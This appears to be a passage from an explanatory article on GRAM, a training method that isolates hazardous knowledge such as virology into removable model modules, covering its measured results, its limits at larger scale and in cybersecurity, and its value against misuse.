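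GRAM had its clearest advantage when only half of the training data carried labels, which is closer to the conditions a developer would face. The researchers measured the remaining knowledge as a compute ratio. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, meaning that it predicted text from the removed fields as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Models trained on filtered data scored 0.85, because the filter missed the unlabelled papers. GRAM probably did better because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

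Much of the 0.60 ratio probably reflects general skill with language rather than remaining knowledge. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model never trained on one story topic still scored 0.65 on it. The measure is therefore useful for comparing methods, but it cannot show whether the model could still help someone grow a virus.

The separation improved as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each, and the largest GRAM model gave an anomalous result on virology that they attribute to its settings. They have not tested GRAM on a model of commercial size, and they do not know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A simpler method, which adds small adapters to a finished general model, did about as well when every document had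 a label, but worked less well when several adapters were active together.

Some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly. Virology has its own literature, but finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as writing a good program. Removing everything useful to a hacker might also make the model worse at programming, so GRAM will probably suit biology better than cybersecurity.

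With GRAM, an unapproved user who got past the refusals and filters would reach a model with less knowledge. A developer could also delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights, a protection that customer checks cannot provide, though anyone with enough suitable data and computing power could train the missing knowledge back in. GRAM would not help a developer decide whom to trust, and an approved user could still misuse a module.
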